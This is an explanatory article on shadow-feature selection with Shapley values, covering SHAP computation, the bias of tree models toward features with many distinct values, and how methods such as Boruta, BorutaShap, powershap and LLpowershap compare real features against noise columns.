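# Shadow-feature selection with Shapley values: testing a model's inputs against injected noise

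## Trained models, features and Shapley values

Shadow-feature selection is a procedure for finding which columns of a data table help predict an outcome. An analyst adds columns of artificial noise to the table, trains a predictive model on the enlarged table, and measures how much each column contributes to the model's predictions. The analyst then keeps only the real columns that contribute more than the noise. Many versions of the procedure measure the contribution with the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951. Analysts usually use the procedure to cut a table of hundreds or thousands of columns down to those worth studying further.

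### Learning from a table

Each row of such a table describes one case, say a patient, and each column holds one feature, such as age or blood pressure. Another column records the outcome, for instance whether the patient died during the study. In supervised learning, a program adjusts a model until its outputs are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. The aim is to predict outcomes for rows that were not used in the fitting.

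Much of the work on Shapley values concerns decision trees. A tree sends each row left or right through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the row reaches an endpoint, or leaf. The number stored in that leaf is the tree's output. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the share of "yes" among the training rows in the leaf. This share is less reliable when the leaf holds few rows, a weakness that Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examine in detail in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. One additional row can move a share of 1 in 3 by about 17 percentage points, but a share of 20 in 60 by only about one.

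Practitioners usually combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest averages the predictions of trees grown on different random samples of the rows, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used boosting to predict mortality from 79 features of 14,407 Americans, and their model had 6,765 trees. Boosted trees beat linear models and neural networks on all three of their medical datasets. But a model with that many trees is too large for anyone to read, so people want a number that summarises what each feature does.

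A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in its training data. If the three oldest patients happen to have survived, a deep enough tree can isolate them in a leaf and predict survival for anyone of that age. This is called overfitting, which means that the model fits the training rows better than it predicts new ones. Analysts detect it by testing the model on rows held back from training. For the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues trained on 64 per cent of the rows, chose the settings on another 16 per cent and measured accuracy on the remaining 20. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the table into k parts and trains k times, each time testing on the part left out. In a random forest, each tree trains on a random sample that misses some of the table, and the missed rows, called out-of-bag rows, serve as held-out data for that tree.

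### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset S of them. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what a player adds on arrival, over all n! possible orders.

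The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the players' values sum to v of all players minus v of no players. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every subset receive the same value. The null player property means that a player who adds nothing to any subset receives zero. Additivity means that when two games are added together, each player's values in them also add, so a program can compute Shapley values for each tree in an ensemble and sum them.

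To apply the formula to a model, one treats the features as players and takes v(S) to be the model's average output when only the features in S are known. Consider a model with three features,

f = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The third feature does not appear in the formula. For the row (1, 1, 1) the output is 5. With nothing known, the average output is 2. Knowing that x₁ = 1 raises the average to 4, knowing only that x₂ = 1 raises it to 2.5, and knowing both gives 5. So if x₁ arrives before x₂, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ arrives before x₁, it adds 0.5 and x₁ then adds 2.5. Each case covers half of the six orders, and x₃ adds nothing wherever it comes. The Shapley values are 2.25 for x₁, 0.75 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. They sum to 3, which is the output of 5 minus the average of 2.

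With 79 features there are 2⁷⁹ subsets, about 6 × 10²³, which is too many to evaluate directly. General-purpose programs therefore sample subsets or orders at random. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents TreeSHAP, a faster method for trees whose running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. TreeSHAP is part of SHAP, a family of methods and software that computes Shapley values for single predictions.

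### Filling in hidden features

A model needs a value for every feature, so "only x₁ is known" has no meaning until someone decides which values to use for the others. The common choices agree when the features are independent, as in the example, but can differ widely when they are correlated.

Interventional Shapley values fill in the hidden features from randomly chosen rows of the data, regardless of the known ones. The resulting combinations can be absurd, such as an adult's height with an infant's weight. But as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains, these values, which it calls "marginal", describe the model's functional form. A feature that does not appear in the model's formula gets exactly zero.

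Conditional Shapley values fill in the hidden features from their distribution given the known ones. Suppose x₃ in the example were an exact copy of x₂. Knowing x₃ would then reveal x₂, so the conditional values at (1, 1, 1) would be 2.33, 0.33 and 0.33, even though x₃ is absent from f. The interventional values would stay at 2.25, 0.75 and 0. Chen and colleagues describe a real case, a mortality model that did not include body mass index. The index still received high conditional values because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Conditional values are also hard to estimate, because hardly any rows will match an exact value such as a height of 5.879 feet.

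The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP computes its averages from the tree itself. When a test uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the row would take, and when the feature is hidden, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. For example, a tree might test for fever and cough and output 1 only for patients with both, with a quarter of the training rows in each of its four leaves. For a patient with a fever whose cough status is hidden, the algorithm gives ½. Lundberg and Lee meant this as a fast estimate of the conditional average, but the estimate is biased. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) traces the path-dependent values to a game that depends on the particular trained ensemble, whereas interventional values depend only on the output the model gives for each input.

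The choice is easy to overlook. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, notes that the path-dependent and interventional versions of TreeSHAP give different results whenever features are correlated. The software's default was the path-dependent version in 2019 and the interventional version by 2023, so a published analysis that omits the setting could have used either.

### From single predictions to a global score

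A Shapley value explains one prediction. To rank features over a whole table, practitioners average each feature's absolute Shapley value over the rows. This average is called the global SHAP score. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) define it formally as the expected absolute value over the data distribution. They note that scientists in many fields now use it to drop features with low scores.

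For the worked example, four kinds of row are equally likely:

| x₁, x₂ | Output | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | −2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| Mean absolute value | | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Without the absolute values, both columns would average to zero and the two features would look useless. But taking absolute values also stops errors from cancelling. If a feature raises some predictions and lowers others for no good reason, every change adds to its score.

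### Shapley values of the loss

The global SHAP score doesn't use the recorded outcome. It measures how far a feature moves the trained model's predictions, whether towards the truth or away from it. An alternative is to let v(S) be the model's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and divide that loss among the features.

The difference shows in the row (1, 1, 1), where the model's output is 5. With squared error as the loss and hidden features filled in interventionally, the loss-based Shapley value of x₂ is −1.5 if the recorded outcome is 5, because knowing x₂ reduces the error on average. If the recorded outcome is 3, the value is +1.5, because knowing x₂ pushes the prediction past the target. The Shapley value of x₂ for the output is 0.75 in both cases.

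The sign of a loss-based value now distinguishes help from harm, so one averages these values over rows without taking absolute values. This average is the idea behind SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). SAGE values sum to the predictive power of all the features together.

A model that has overfitted a noise feature can use it to lower the loss on training rows, but on unseen rows the feature helps only by luck. In the simulations in *LLpowershap* (Madakkatel and Hyppönen, 2024), the loss-based values of noise features were roughly 1.5 to 4 times smaller on unseen rows than on training rows, while informative features showed no such drop. Computing the values on unseen rows thus reduces the credit wrongly given to noise features, though it did not remove it in these simulations.

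### The vocabulary of testing

Statisticians use a hypothesis test to decide whether a score is higher than chance would produce. They try to rule out the null hypothesis, which here is that the feature carries no information about the outcome. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The analyst fixes a cut-off in advance, often 0.05 or 0.01, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it.

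A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which in feature selection means keeping an uninformative feature. Across 100 uninformative features, a valid test with a cut-off of 0.05 produces up to five false positives on average. Power is the probability that the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and so keeps an informative feature. It rises with more data and falls with a stricter cut-off. Madakkatel and Hyppönen set the cut-off at 0.01 by default and aim for a power of 0.99. Their null hypothesis, which is narrower than the one above, is that the feature's Shapley values over repeated trainings have the same distribution as those of the strongest noise feature.

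### Why zero cannot serve as the cut-off

The null-player property guarantees a Shapley value of zero only for features that the model does not use, and trained models do use uninformative features. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) observes that trees split on them, particularly near the bottom. An analyst therefore needs a stricter test than keeping every feature with a global SHAP score above zero.

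In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and included each passenger's ID number along with age, sex and class. The ID number received a global SHAP score above zero. Loecher considers this a violation of "missingness", one of SHAP's founding properties, by which absent features get no credit. That seems too harsh, because the forest did split on the ID number, so its predictions depended on it. The score accurately describes the forest and is misleading only if read as evidence that ID numbers were related to survival.

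Some uninformative features get higher scores than others, so a fixed cut-off somewhat above zero does not reliably separate them from informative ones. Loecher simulated 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, none of them related to the outcome. The continuous feature and those with many categories got much higher scores than the rest. The bias persisted when he made the two-category feature informative, with a 35 per cent chance of a positive outcome in one category and 65 per cent in the other.

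In a larger simulation with 1,000 rows, five informative features and 45 uninformative ones, a randomly chosen informative feature outscored a randomly chosen uninformative one only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Computing the scores on out-of-bag rows raised the figure to 73 per cent. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 2,000 rows and got 82 per cent, or 85 with out-of-bag rows, so the size of the problem varies with the set-up. One factor is tree depth. In the simulations in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019), the bias of SHAP grew as the trees became deeper.

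Other kinds of model are affected too, sometimes more than trees. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) compared twelve kinds of model on 199 peptides, short protein fragments that are candidates for cancer vaccines. One feature, the gene each peptide came from, had 173 different values. In the five models that fit a separate weight for every category, this feature accounted for between 68.7 and 81.7 per cent of the total SHAP score. In the tree-based models it accounted for at most 3.7 per cent. Removing the feature lowered the average accuracy of the twelve models only slightly, from 0.719 to 0.714.

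González then shuffled the categorical columns at random, which destroyed any link between gene and outcome, and retrained the models. In four of the five, the shuffled gene column received almost the same share as the real one. In the fifth, the real column received 1.45 times the share of the shuffled one, but the shuffled runs varied so implausibly little that González drew no conclusion from the result. The share that noise receives therefore depends on both the model and the column, and a score of 70 per cent can be no further above the noise than a score of zero.

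## What makes a noise feature a fair comparison

González could tell that the gene column's 70 per cent share meant little because a shuffled version of the same column received nearly as much. Shadow-feature selection makes this check routine. It uses a noise feature's score to estimate what an uninformative feature would get from the same model. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two features are alike. If the training program produces higher scores for one kind of noise than another, the comparison will be too strict for some real features and too lenient for others.

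The idea is older than SHAP. Stoppiglia, Dreyfus, Dubois and Oussar described it in "Ranking a Random Feature for Variable and Feature Selection", published in a special issue of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2003. Their method ranks features by how strongly each one correlates with what the higher-ranked features leave unexplained. It includes a random feature, the "probe", in the same ranking to show where to stop selecting features. Stoppiglia and Dreyfus had already worked on this stopping problem in a 1998 conference paper with Oukhellou, Aknin and colleagues on classifying signals from non-destructive testing.

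The kind of noise in the probe hardly matters when features are ranked by linear correlation. Shuffling a column of n values gives it an average squared correlation of 1/(n − 1) with the outcome, whether the column holds yes/no answers or measurements to six decimal places. With decision trees, the kind of noise does matter. *Feature Selection with Ensembles*, which applied noise probes to tree ensembles in 2009 under the name "artificial contrast variables", also had to change how the trees grow, because columns with many distinct values made the ranking unreliable.

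### Exchangeable columns

Two columns are exchangeable if swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the whole table, outcome included, unchanged. An uninformative feature and a noise feature meet this definition when their values follow the same distribution and both have the same relationship to every other column. A training program that ignores the order of the columns then cannot favour either, so in any one run each is equally likely to get the higher score. (Many programs break ties by position, and noise features usually stand last in the table, but this matters only where ties are common.)

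Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just Add Noise*, prove a result of this kind for trees. If a table has p exchangeable continuous columns, all unrelated to the outcome, each column's expected share of the total importance is 1/p. The result follows from symmetry alone, so it also holds for shares of the global SHAP score, although the paper uses a different measure of importance.

In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) simulated an outcome that depended on three features, and added three unrelated columns of uniform random numbers. They then trained boosted trees with XGBoost. With 5,000 rows and a noisy outcome, the three unrelated columns received 10.7, 10.6 and 10.6 per cent of the total SHAP score, averaged over 2,000 repetitions. A uniform noise column added for comparison would have been a fourth column of the same kind,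 so it would have given an accurate estimate of the credit due to chance. That estimate would have been uncomfortably high, because one of the informative features, which the experimenters had rounded to one decimal place, averaged only 11.5 per cent.

Exchangeability in one run does not extend to a series of runs. Many procedures retrain the model repeatedly, drawing new noise each time but keeping the real columns fixed. An uninformative feature that happens to correlate with the outcome in the data therefore has the same correlation in every run, while the noise's chance correlation changes.

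### How a tree comes to split on noise

A tree-building program starts with all the training rows in one group, called a node. For each feature, it tries the possible ways of dividing the rows in two and computes the impurity decrease for each division. This is the variance of the outcome in the node minus the average variance in the two parts, weighted by their size. The program makes the division with the largest decrease, then repeats the procedure in each part.

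*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* points out that the impurity decrease can never be negative. Splitting the rows on pure noise therefore almost always looks like a small improvement, and the basic procedure doesn't check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. An uninformative feature is chosen whenever its best split happens to reduce impurity the most, which is more likely if it can split the rows in many ways.

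Consider a node with six rows, three with an outcome of 1 and three with an outcome of 0, so that the variance is 0.25. One noise column holds yes/no values, three of each, and can divide the rows in only one way. Another is continuous, with six different values, and can divide them in five. If each column is in random order, the best impurity decrease it can offer has the following distribution:

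| Best impurity decrease | Yes/no column | Continuous column |
|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.050 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.125 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.250 | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.108 |

Splitting on the continuous column can always lower the variance by at least 0.05, because cutting off the row at either end lowers it by that much. Splitting on the yes/no column lowers it by less than 0.05 nine times out of ten. The program will therefore split on the continuous column 90 per cent of the time and on the yes/no column 9 per cent of the time, with a tie in the other 1 per cent. If the columns were exchangeable, the program would be equally likely to split on either one.

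Li and Melikechi count n − 1 possible divisions for a continuous column in a node of n rows, and at most 2^(K−1) − 1 for a column with K categories. That limit is 1 for two categories, 7 for four, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. A continuous column in a table of 120 rows allows only 119 divisions. But many programs number the categories and cut at a threshold, which leaves only K − 1 divisions. Either way, a larger table raises the count for a continuous column but not the limit for a categorical one.

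From this, Li and Melikechi prove that when no feature is informative, the probability that a tree's first split is on a continuous column rather than a categorical one approaches 1 as the number of rows, n, grows. A categorical column offers a fixed number of possible splits, and on pure noise the best gain among them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The best gain among a continuous column's n − 1 possible splits shrinks slightly more slowly, so in a large enough table it is nearly always the largest. They also prove that if a tree's depth is limited and every node that splits holds at least a fixed fraction of the rows, the probability that the tree ever splits on a categorical column tends to zero.

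These theorems come from an analysis of impurity importance (also called mean decrease in impurity, or MDI), which sums the impurity decreases of all the splits on a feature. They give no formula for Shapley values, but they are relevant to SHAP because a feature that no tree splits on has an interventional Shapley value of exactly zero. However, the second theorem does not cover the deep trees with tiny nodes that random forests usually contain, and those trees do split on categorical noise.

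The bias remains when features are informative. Li and Melikechi take the model

Y = X + Z + ε

where X is continuous, Z is either 1 or −1, ε is random error, and all three are independent with a variance of 1. X and Z are equally useful for predicting Y. But once a tree has split on Z, every row in each part has the same value of Z, so there is nothing left to split. All the later splits fall on X, including those that merely fit the random error. In a fully grown tree, the share of impurity importance that goes to X tends to two-thirds, and that of Z to one-third.

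How much credit noise can collect in total depends on how far the trees grow. If no feature is informative and the program keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, the noise accounts for the entire variance of the outcome. For the general case, *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* gives an upper bound on the expected impurity importance of all noise features together. The bound is proportional to

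d log(np) / m

where d is the maximum depth, n the number of rows, p the number of features and m the smallest leaf size allowed. At a given depth, requiring 20 rows per leaf instead of one lowers this ceiling by a factor of 20. If all the features are categorical with a limited number of categories, n drops out of the formula.

Li and Melikechi's remedy, which they call jittering, is to add a tiny random number, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, to every value in the categorical columns. Each row then has a distinct value, so every column can be divided in n − 1 places, but the original categories remain far apart. They tested it on simulated tables with 200 rows, 25 continuous features and 25 yes/no features, with five of each kind informative. In the simplest setting, ordinary random forests ranked a random informative feature above a random uninformative one 80 per cent of the time, and often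 placed all 25 continuous features above the yes/no ones. Jittering raised the figure to 94 per cent, or 96 with new random numbers for each tree. It left prediction errors on 51 real datasets essentially unchanged.

### The same bias in Shapley values

Shapley values inherit some of this bias from the trees. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, returned to the simulation with 120 rows and five features that differ in their number of distinct values. He ran it 100 times with forests of 400 trees. The bias appeared again, but was weaker than in impurity importance. All his scores used interventional Shapley values, so the way path-dependent values divide credit cannot explain the bias.

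The same paper shows how odd a single explanation can look. For the Titanic passenger with ID number 42, the ID number made the second-largest contribution to the predicted chance of survival, and ticket class made the smallest of the four. When Loecher scrambled the ID numbers across passengers, the spread of their Shapley values barely changed, so the ID number fails this small-scale shadow-feature comparison.

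The evidence of cardinality bias in boosted trees is weaker. Dunn and colleagues ran one experiment with seven continuous features, three of which determined the outcome, and then repeated it after rounding four of the seven to 2, 4, 10 and 20 distinct values. Irrelevant features received roughly the same share of the SHAP score from XGBoost models in both experiments. But they reported only the combined share, which could stay constant even if credit moved from the coarse features to the fine ones. Li and Melikechi found that jittering hardly changed how well XGBoost's importance scores ranked features, but it improved the final selection when they added a procedure to control false discoveries. Cardinality bias is probably less of a problem for boosted trees than for deep random forests, but analysts cannot assume that it is absent.

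### One uniform column

The design that takes the least computation adds a single noise feature. *Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) uses a column of random numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and redraws it for each training run. It avoids shuffled copies of every feature because doubling the number of columns makes some models, such as neural networks, much slower to train.

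Powershap assumes that an informative feature affects the predictions more than a random one does. If this is true, the method won't drop informative features, but it could still select uninformative ones. Limiting these false positives requires a different guarantee, based on exchangeability, that an uninformative feature has no larger effect than the random one.

For trees, a uniform column is a good match for any continuous uninformative feature that is independent of the others. A tree uses only the order of the values, so the shape of their distribution makes almost no difference. A uniform column is a poor match for a yes/no feature. In the six-row example, a tree would choose an uninformative yes/no feature over a continuous noise column for the split only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in a fair comparison. That makes false positives rare, but it also makes informative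 yes/no features harder to select. For example, a feature recording whether patients took a drug that improves survival would be selected only if the drug's effect were large enough to outweigh the extra credit that the noise column gets from its many distinct values.

The opposite error occurs when a real feature gives the model more ways to fit chance patterns than the noise does. González's gene column is an extreme case, because five of the models fitted a separate weight for every gene but would have fitted only one for a uniform noise column. The gene column would almost certainly have passed the test whether or not it was informative. In tree models, a category with twenty unordered values can have the same advantage if the program allows every possible grouping.

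Jittering could remove the mismatch for yes/no features. If a yes/no column carries no information, jittering turns it into a column of distinct values in random order, which makes it exchangeable with uniform noise in a tree model. Li and Melikechi did not test this use of jittering, and their results concern the importance scores built into tree software, not Shapley values.

### Several noise columns

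LLpowershap adds five noise columns, drawn from uniform, normal, exponential, logistic and Cauchy distributions, and in each run compares the real features with whichever of the five scores highest. Madakkatel and Hyppönen switched from one noise column to five after selection with a single column had kept as many as 15 uninformative features. They argue that real features also have characteristic distributions; for example, incomes are skewed and heights are roughly normal.

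Madakkatel and Hyppönen used trees throughout, and for trees the variety of shapes should matter little, because all five columns are continuous and differ only in the spacing of their values. The improvement more likely comes from taking the highest of five scores, which raises the threshold for every feature alike. Madakkatel and Hyppönen acknowledge that five columns with the same distribution might be enough. The shapes would matter more in a linear model or a neural network, since a Cauchy column contains a few enormous values that can dominate a fitted weight. None of the five columns has only two values, so the handicap for yes/no features remains and becomes larger with either kind of model.

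They also tried replacing the uniform column with a shuffled copy of the most important real feature, and saw no benefit. But their simulated features were all continuous, so matching the noise to one of them could hardly have helped. We can learn little from this result about tables that mix continuous and categorical features.

### Shuffled copies of every feature

BorutaShap, a version of the earlier method Boruta that uses Shapley values, adds a shuffled copy of each real feature, called a shadow. The shadow has the same distinct values, rare categories and outliers as the original, so it suits any kind of model or column. A feature and its shadow are exchangeable if the feature is uninformative and independent of the other features. The second condition often fails, and shuffling then destroys the feature's correlations with the rest of the table. Knockoffs address this problem.

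Doubling the number of columns takes more time and memory, and it also changes the model. Each split in a random forest considers only a small random subset of the columns. If half the columns are noise, each informative feature is considered about half as often, and the forest splits on noise more often than the one the analyst meant to study, which is trained on the original columns alone.

A shadow is also a fair comparison only for the feature it was copied from. BorutaShap compares every real feature with the highest-scoring shadow in the table, so a yes/no feature usually has to outscore the shadow of some continuous feature. This loses much of the benefit of matching each shadow to its original. González avoided this by comparing the real gene column only with the shuffled gene column.

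### Shuffled outcomes

Another approach shuffles the outcome column instead of adding noise columns. The analyst trains a model on the real table and records each feature's score, then repeatedly shuffles the outcome, retrains, and records the scores again. This gives each feature its own set of null scores, from models in which it could not have been informative. Its p-value is the share of null scores that are at least as high as its real score. *Permutation importance* (2010), by Altmann and colleagues, introduced a version of this to correct the bias of random forests toward categorical features with many categories. To reduce retraining, this version fits a standard distribution, such as the normal or the gamma, to a smaller number of null scores and computes the p-value from the fitted distribution. Shapicant applies the shuffling approach to Shapley values, which it computes on rows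 outside the training set, averaging the positive and negative values separately.

Shuffling the outcome largely cancels out cardinality bias, because each feature serves as its own comparison. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* notes another advantage over shuffling the features, which is that the correlations among them stay intact.

Shuffling the outcome breaks its relationship with every feature at once, so the null scores come from models with no signal to fit. In the real model, many of the splits use informative features, which explain part of the variance and leave less for an uninformative feature to fit. The uninformative feature's null scores therefore tend to be too high, which makes the test too strict.

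Early stopping can reverse the error, making the test too lenient. This common setting stops training boosted trees once accuracy on validation rows stops improving. With shuffled outcomes that happens almost immediately, so the null scores are close to zero. The real model trains for much longer and can fit chance patterns, which can be enough to raise an uninformative feature's score above its null scores. Shapicant does not use early stopping by default, so its test is more likely to be too strict. The comparison is exact only when no feature is informative, because the real run is then equivalent to another shuffle.

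### Scoring on unseen rows

Since no design matches every feature perfectly, it helps to reduce the credit that noise receives. Powershap trains on 80 per cent of the rows and computes the global SHAP score on the other 20 per cent. When Loecher computed the scores for the Titanic forest on out-of-bag rows only, the credit for ID numbers fell but did not disappear. Verhaeghe and colleagues therefore overstate what scoring on held-out rows does when they say that it measures the true, unbiased impact of each feature.

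A split on noise moves the predictions for new rows as well as training rows. On the training rows, it moves them towards the recorded outcomes, because the split was selected to fit them. On new rows, it moves them towards the truth about as often as away from it, but the global SHAP score counts movement in either direction. In the earlier paper from 2020, Loecher multiplied each Shapley value by the outcome (1 for survivors, 0 for the others) before averaging. On out-of-bag rows, this removed the credit for ID numbers.

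The 2023 paper keeps the ordinary Shapley values and shrinks them:

1. Divide the rows into two sets and train a separate forest on each.
2. For the rows in one set, compute every feature's Shapley values twice, once with the forest that trained on those rows and once with the forest that did not.
3. For each feature, fit a straight line through the origin that predicts the second set of values from the first.
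4. Multiply the feature's Shapley values by the slope of that line.

The slope is well above zero for an informative feature, because both forests learn roughly the same thing about it, and close to zero for an uninformative one, because each forest fits different chance patterns. In a simulation with 240 rows, the values from one forest explained 91 per cent of the variation in the other's for the one informative feature, and at most 5 per cent for the four uninformative ones. A final rescaling makes the shrunken values for each row add up to the model's prediction again. For passenger 42, the ID number's contribution became tiny.

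Zhu and colleagues propose a correction that needs neither a second forest nor unseen rows. They imagine adding a few rows with unknown outcomes (two in most of their experiments) to the leaves of the trained trees, and calculate the range of Shapley values that could result. The corrected score averages the smallest absolute value in each range. Columns with many distinct values tend to produce small leaves, where two extra rows can change the output a lot, so these columns' scores fall the most. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction measures how stable a score is, not whether the pattern behind it holds for new rows.

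The two corrections have had mixed results. In Loecher's simulation with 50 features, shrinking raised the rate at which an informative feature outscored an uninformative one from 66 to 89 per cent. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the same simulation, shrinking lowered the rate from 82 to 79 per cent, and their own correction raised it only to 83. Using out-of-bag rows did best in that version. Zhu and colleagues ran only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Their higher starting rate could be due to leaf size, because Loecher allowed leaves with a single row, while they generally required at least five, which limits how much noise a tree can fit. Shrinking therefore seems most useful for deep trees.

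Loss-based Shapley values make better use of unseen rows because they keep the sign that the absolute value discards. This explains the 1.5- to 4-fold drop in LLpowershap's noise scores. Powershap scores features on the validation rows that decide when training stops, so those rows have already influenced the model. LLpowershap avoids this by training on 70 per cent of the rows, using 10 per cent for early stopping and scoring on the remaining 20 per cent. When Madakkatel and Hyppönen scored on the training or validation rows instead, the method worked less well.

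If the noise is exchangeable with the uninformative features, scoring on unseen rows reduces the scores of both by the same factor on average. This makes weak informative features easier to detect without changing the chance of a false positive in a single comparison. If the noise is a poor match, a reduction of this size does not make the comparison fair, because a yes/no feature and a continuous noise column, for example, still start with different amounts of undeserved credit.

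## Rules for comparing real features with noise

After retraining the model several times, the analyst has a list of scores for each real feature and another for the noise. A selection rule uses these scores to determine which features to keep. It has two parts: a benchmark, which is the noise score a real feature has to beat, and a test of whether the feature beats it often enough. The benchmark can be the score of a single noise column, the average of many columns or the highest of many. Boruta, BorutaShap, powershap and LLpowershap make different choices, so a feature can pass under one method and fail under another.

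Suppose an analyst has a table with 20 features and trains a model on it ten times, with new noise each time. These invented scores are for three of the features and three possible benchmarks:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.215 |
| Feature B | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.073 |
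| Feature C | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.051 |
| Single noise column | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.050 |
| Highest of five noise columns | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.073 |
| Highest of twenty shadows | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.086 |

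In practice, each algorithm trains its own models on its own enlarged table, so the scores would differ between algorithms. Using the same scores for all of them isolates the effect of the rules. Feature A scores far above any noise, C looks like noise, and B is the difficult case.

### Boruta

Boruta, an R package described in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010), applies the random probe of Stoppiglia and colleagues to random forests. It is designed to find every feature that carries information about the outcome, even if several carry the same information, because a biologist studying a cancer needs to know all the genes related to it. Removing a feature and checking whether accuracy falls can miss relevant features, because another feature may make up for the loss.

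The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a shuffled copy, or shadow, of every feature. If the table has fewer than five features, add further shadows until there are five.
2. Train a random forest on the enlarged table and compute an importance score for every column.
3. Find the highest score among the shadows, and give a hit to each real feature that scored higher.
4. For each feature without a verdict, test whether its number of hits so far is significantly higher or lower than half the number of runs.
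5. Confirm the features with significantly more hits than that. Reject those with significantly fewer, and remove them and their shadows from the table.
6. Shuffle new shadows and repeat until every feature has a verdict or the number of runs reaches a limit. Features still undecided at that point are "tentative".

Boruta originally scored features by permutation importance, not Shapley values. For each tree that uses a feature, the program shuffles the feature's values among the out-of-bag rows and records how much accuracy the tree loses. It then divides the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses across those trees. Kursa and Rudnicki chose this ratio, which they call a Z score, because it accounts for variation between trees. Despite its name, it does not follow the standard normal distribution, so an analyst cannot look up a p-value for it. Boruta therefore needs shadows,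 whose scores show how high a Z score can get by chance.

One run is not enough, because the scores depend on the random choices made in growing the forest and on how the shadows are shuffled. Kursa and Rudnicki illustrate this with an ozone dataset with twelve features. Boruta trained 48 forests, confirmed nine features and rejected three. The confirmed features beat the benchmark in at least 92 per cent of the runs, but in one run a shadow scored higher than two of them ever did.

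Counting hits ignores how large each win is, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. Kursa and Rudnicki (2026), in *Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection*, the manual for version 10 of the package, point out that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores gives the same result. Boruta can therefore use almost any importance score, including a Shapley value.

The 2010 paper describes step 4 only as a two-sided test of equality with the best shadow. Kursa (2016), in *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns*, is more specific, explaining that Boruta compares the proportion of hits with one half. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) identifies the test as a binomial test. If a feature and the best shadow are evenly matched, each run is like a coin toss, and the probability of h hits or fewer in n runs is

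P(X ≤ h) = [ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, h) ] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

In the example, B beats the best of the twenty shadows only in runs 2 and 6. The probability of two hits or fewer in ten runs is (1 + 10 + 45)/1024 = 56/1024, or about 0.055. This is above the cut-off of 0.05, so Boruta leaves B undecided. It confirms A, which has ten hits, and rejects C, which has none, because each result has a probability of 1/1024. If B missed in the next run, Boruta would reject it, since the probability of two hits or fewer in eleven runs is 0.033.

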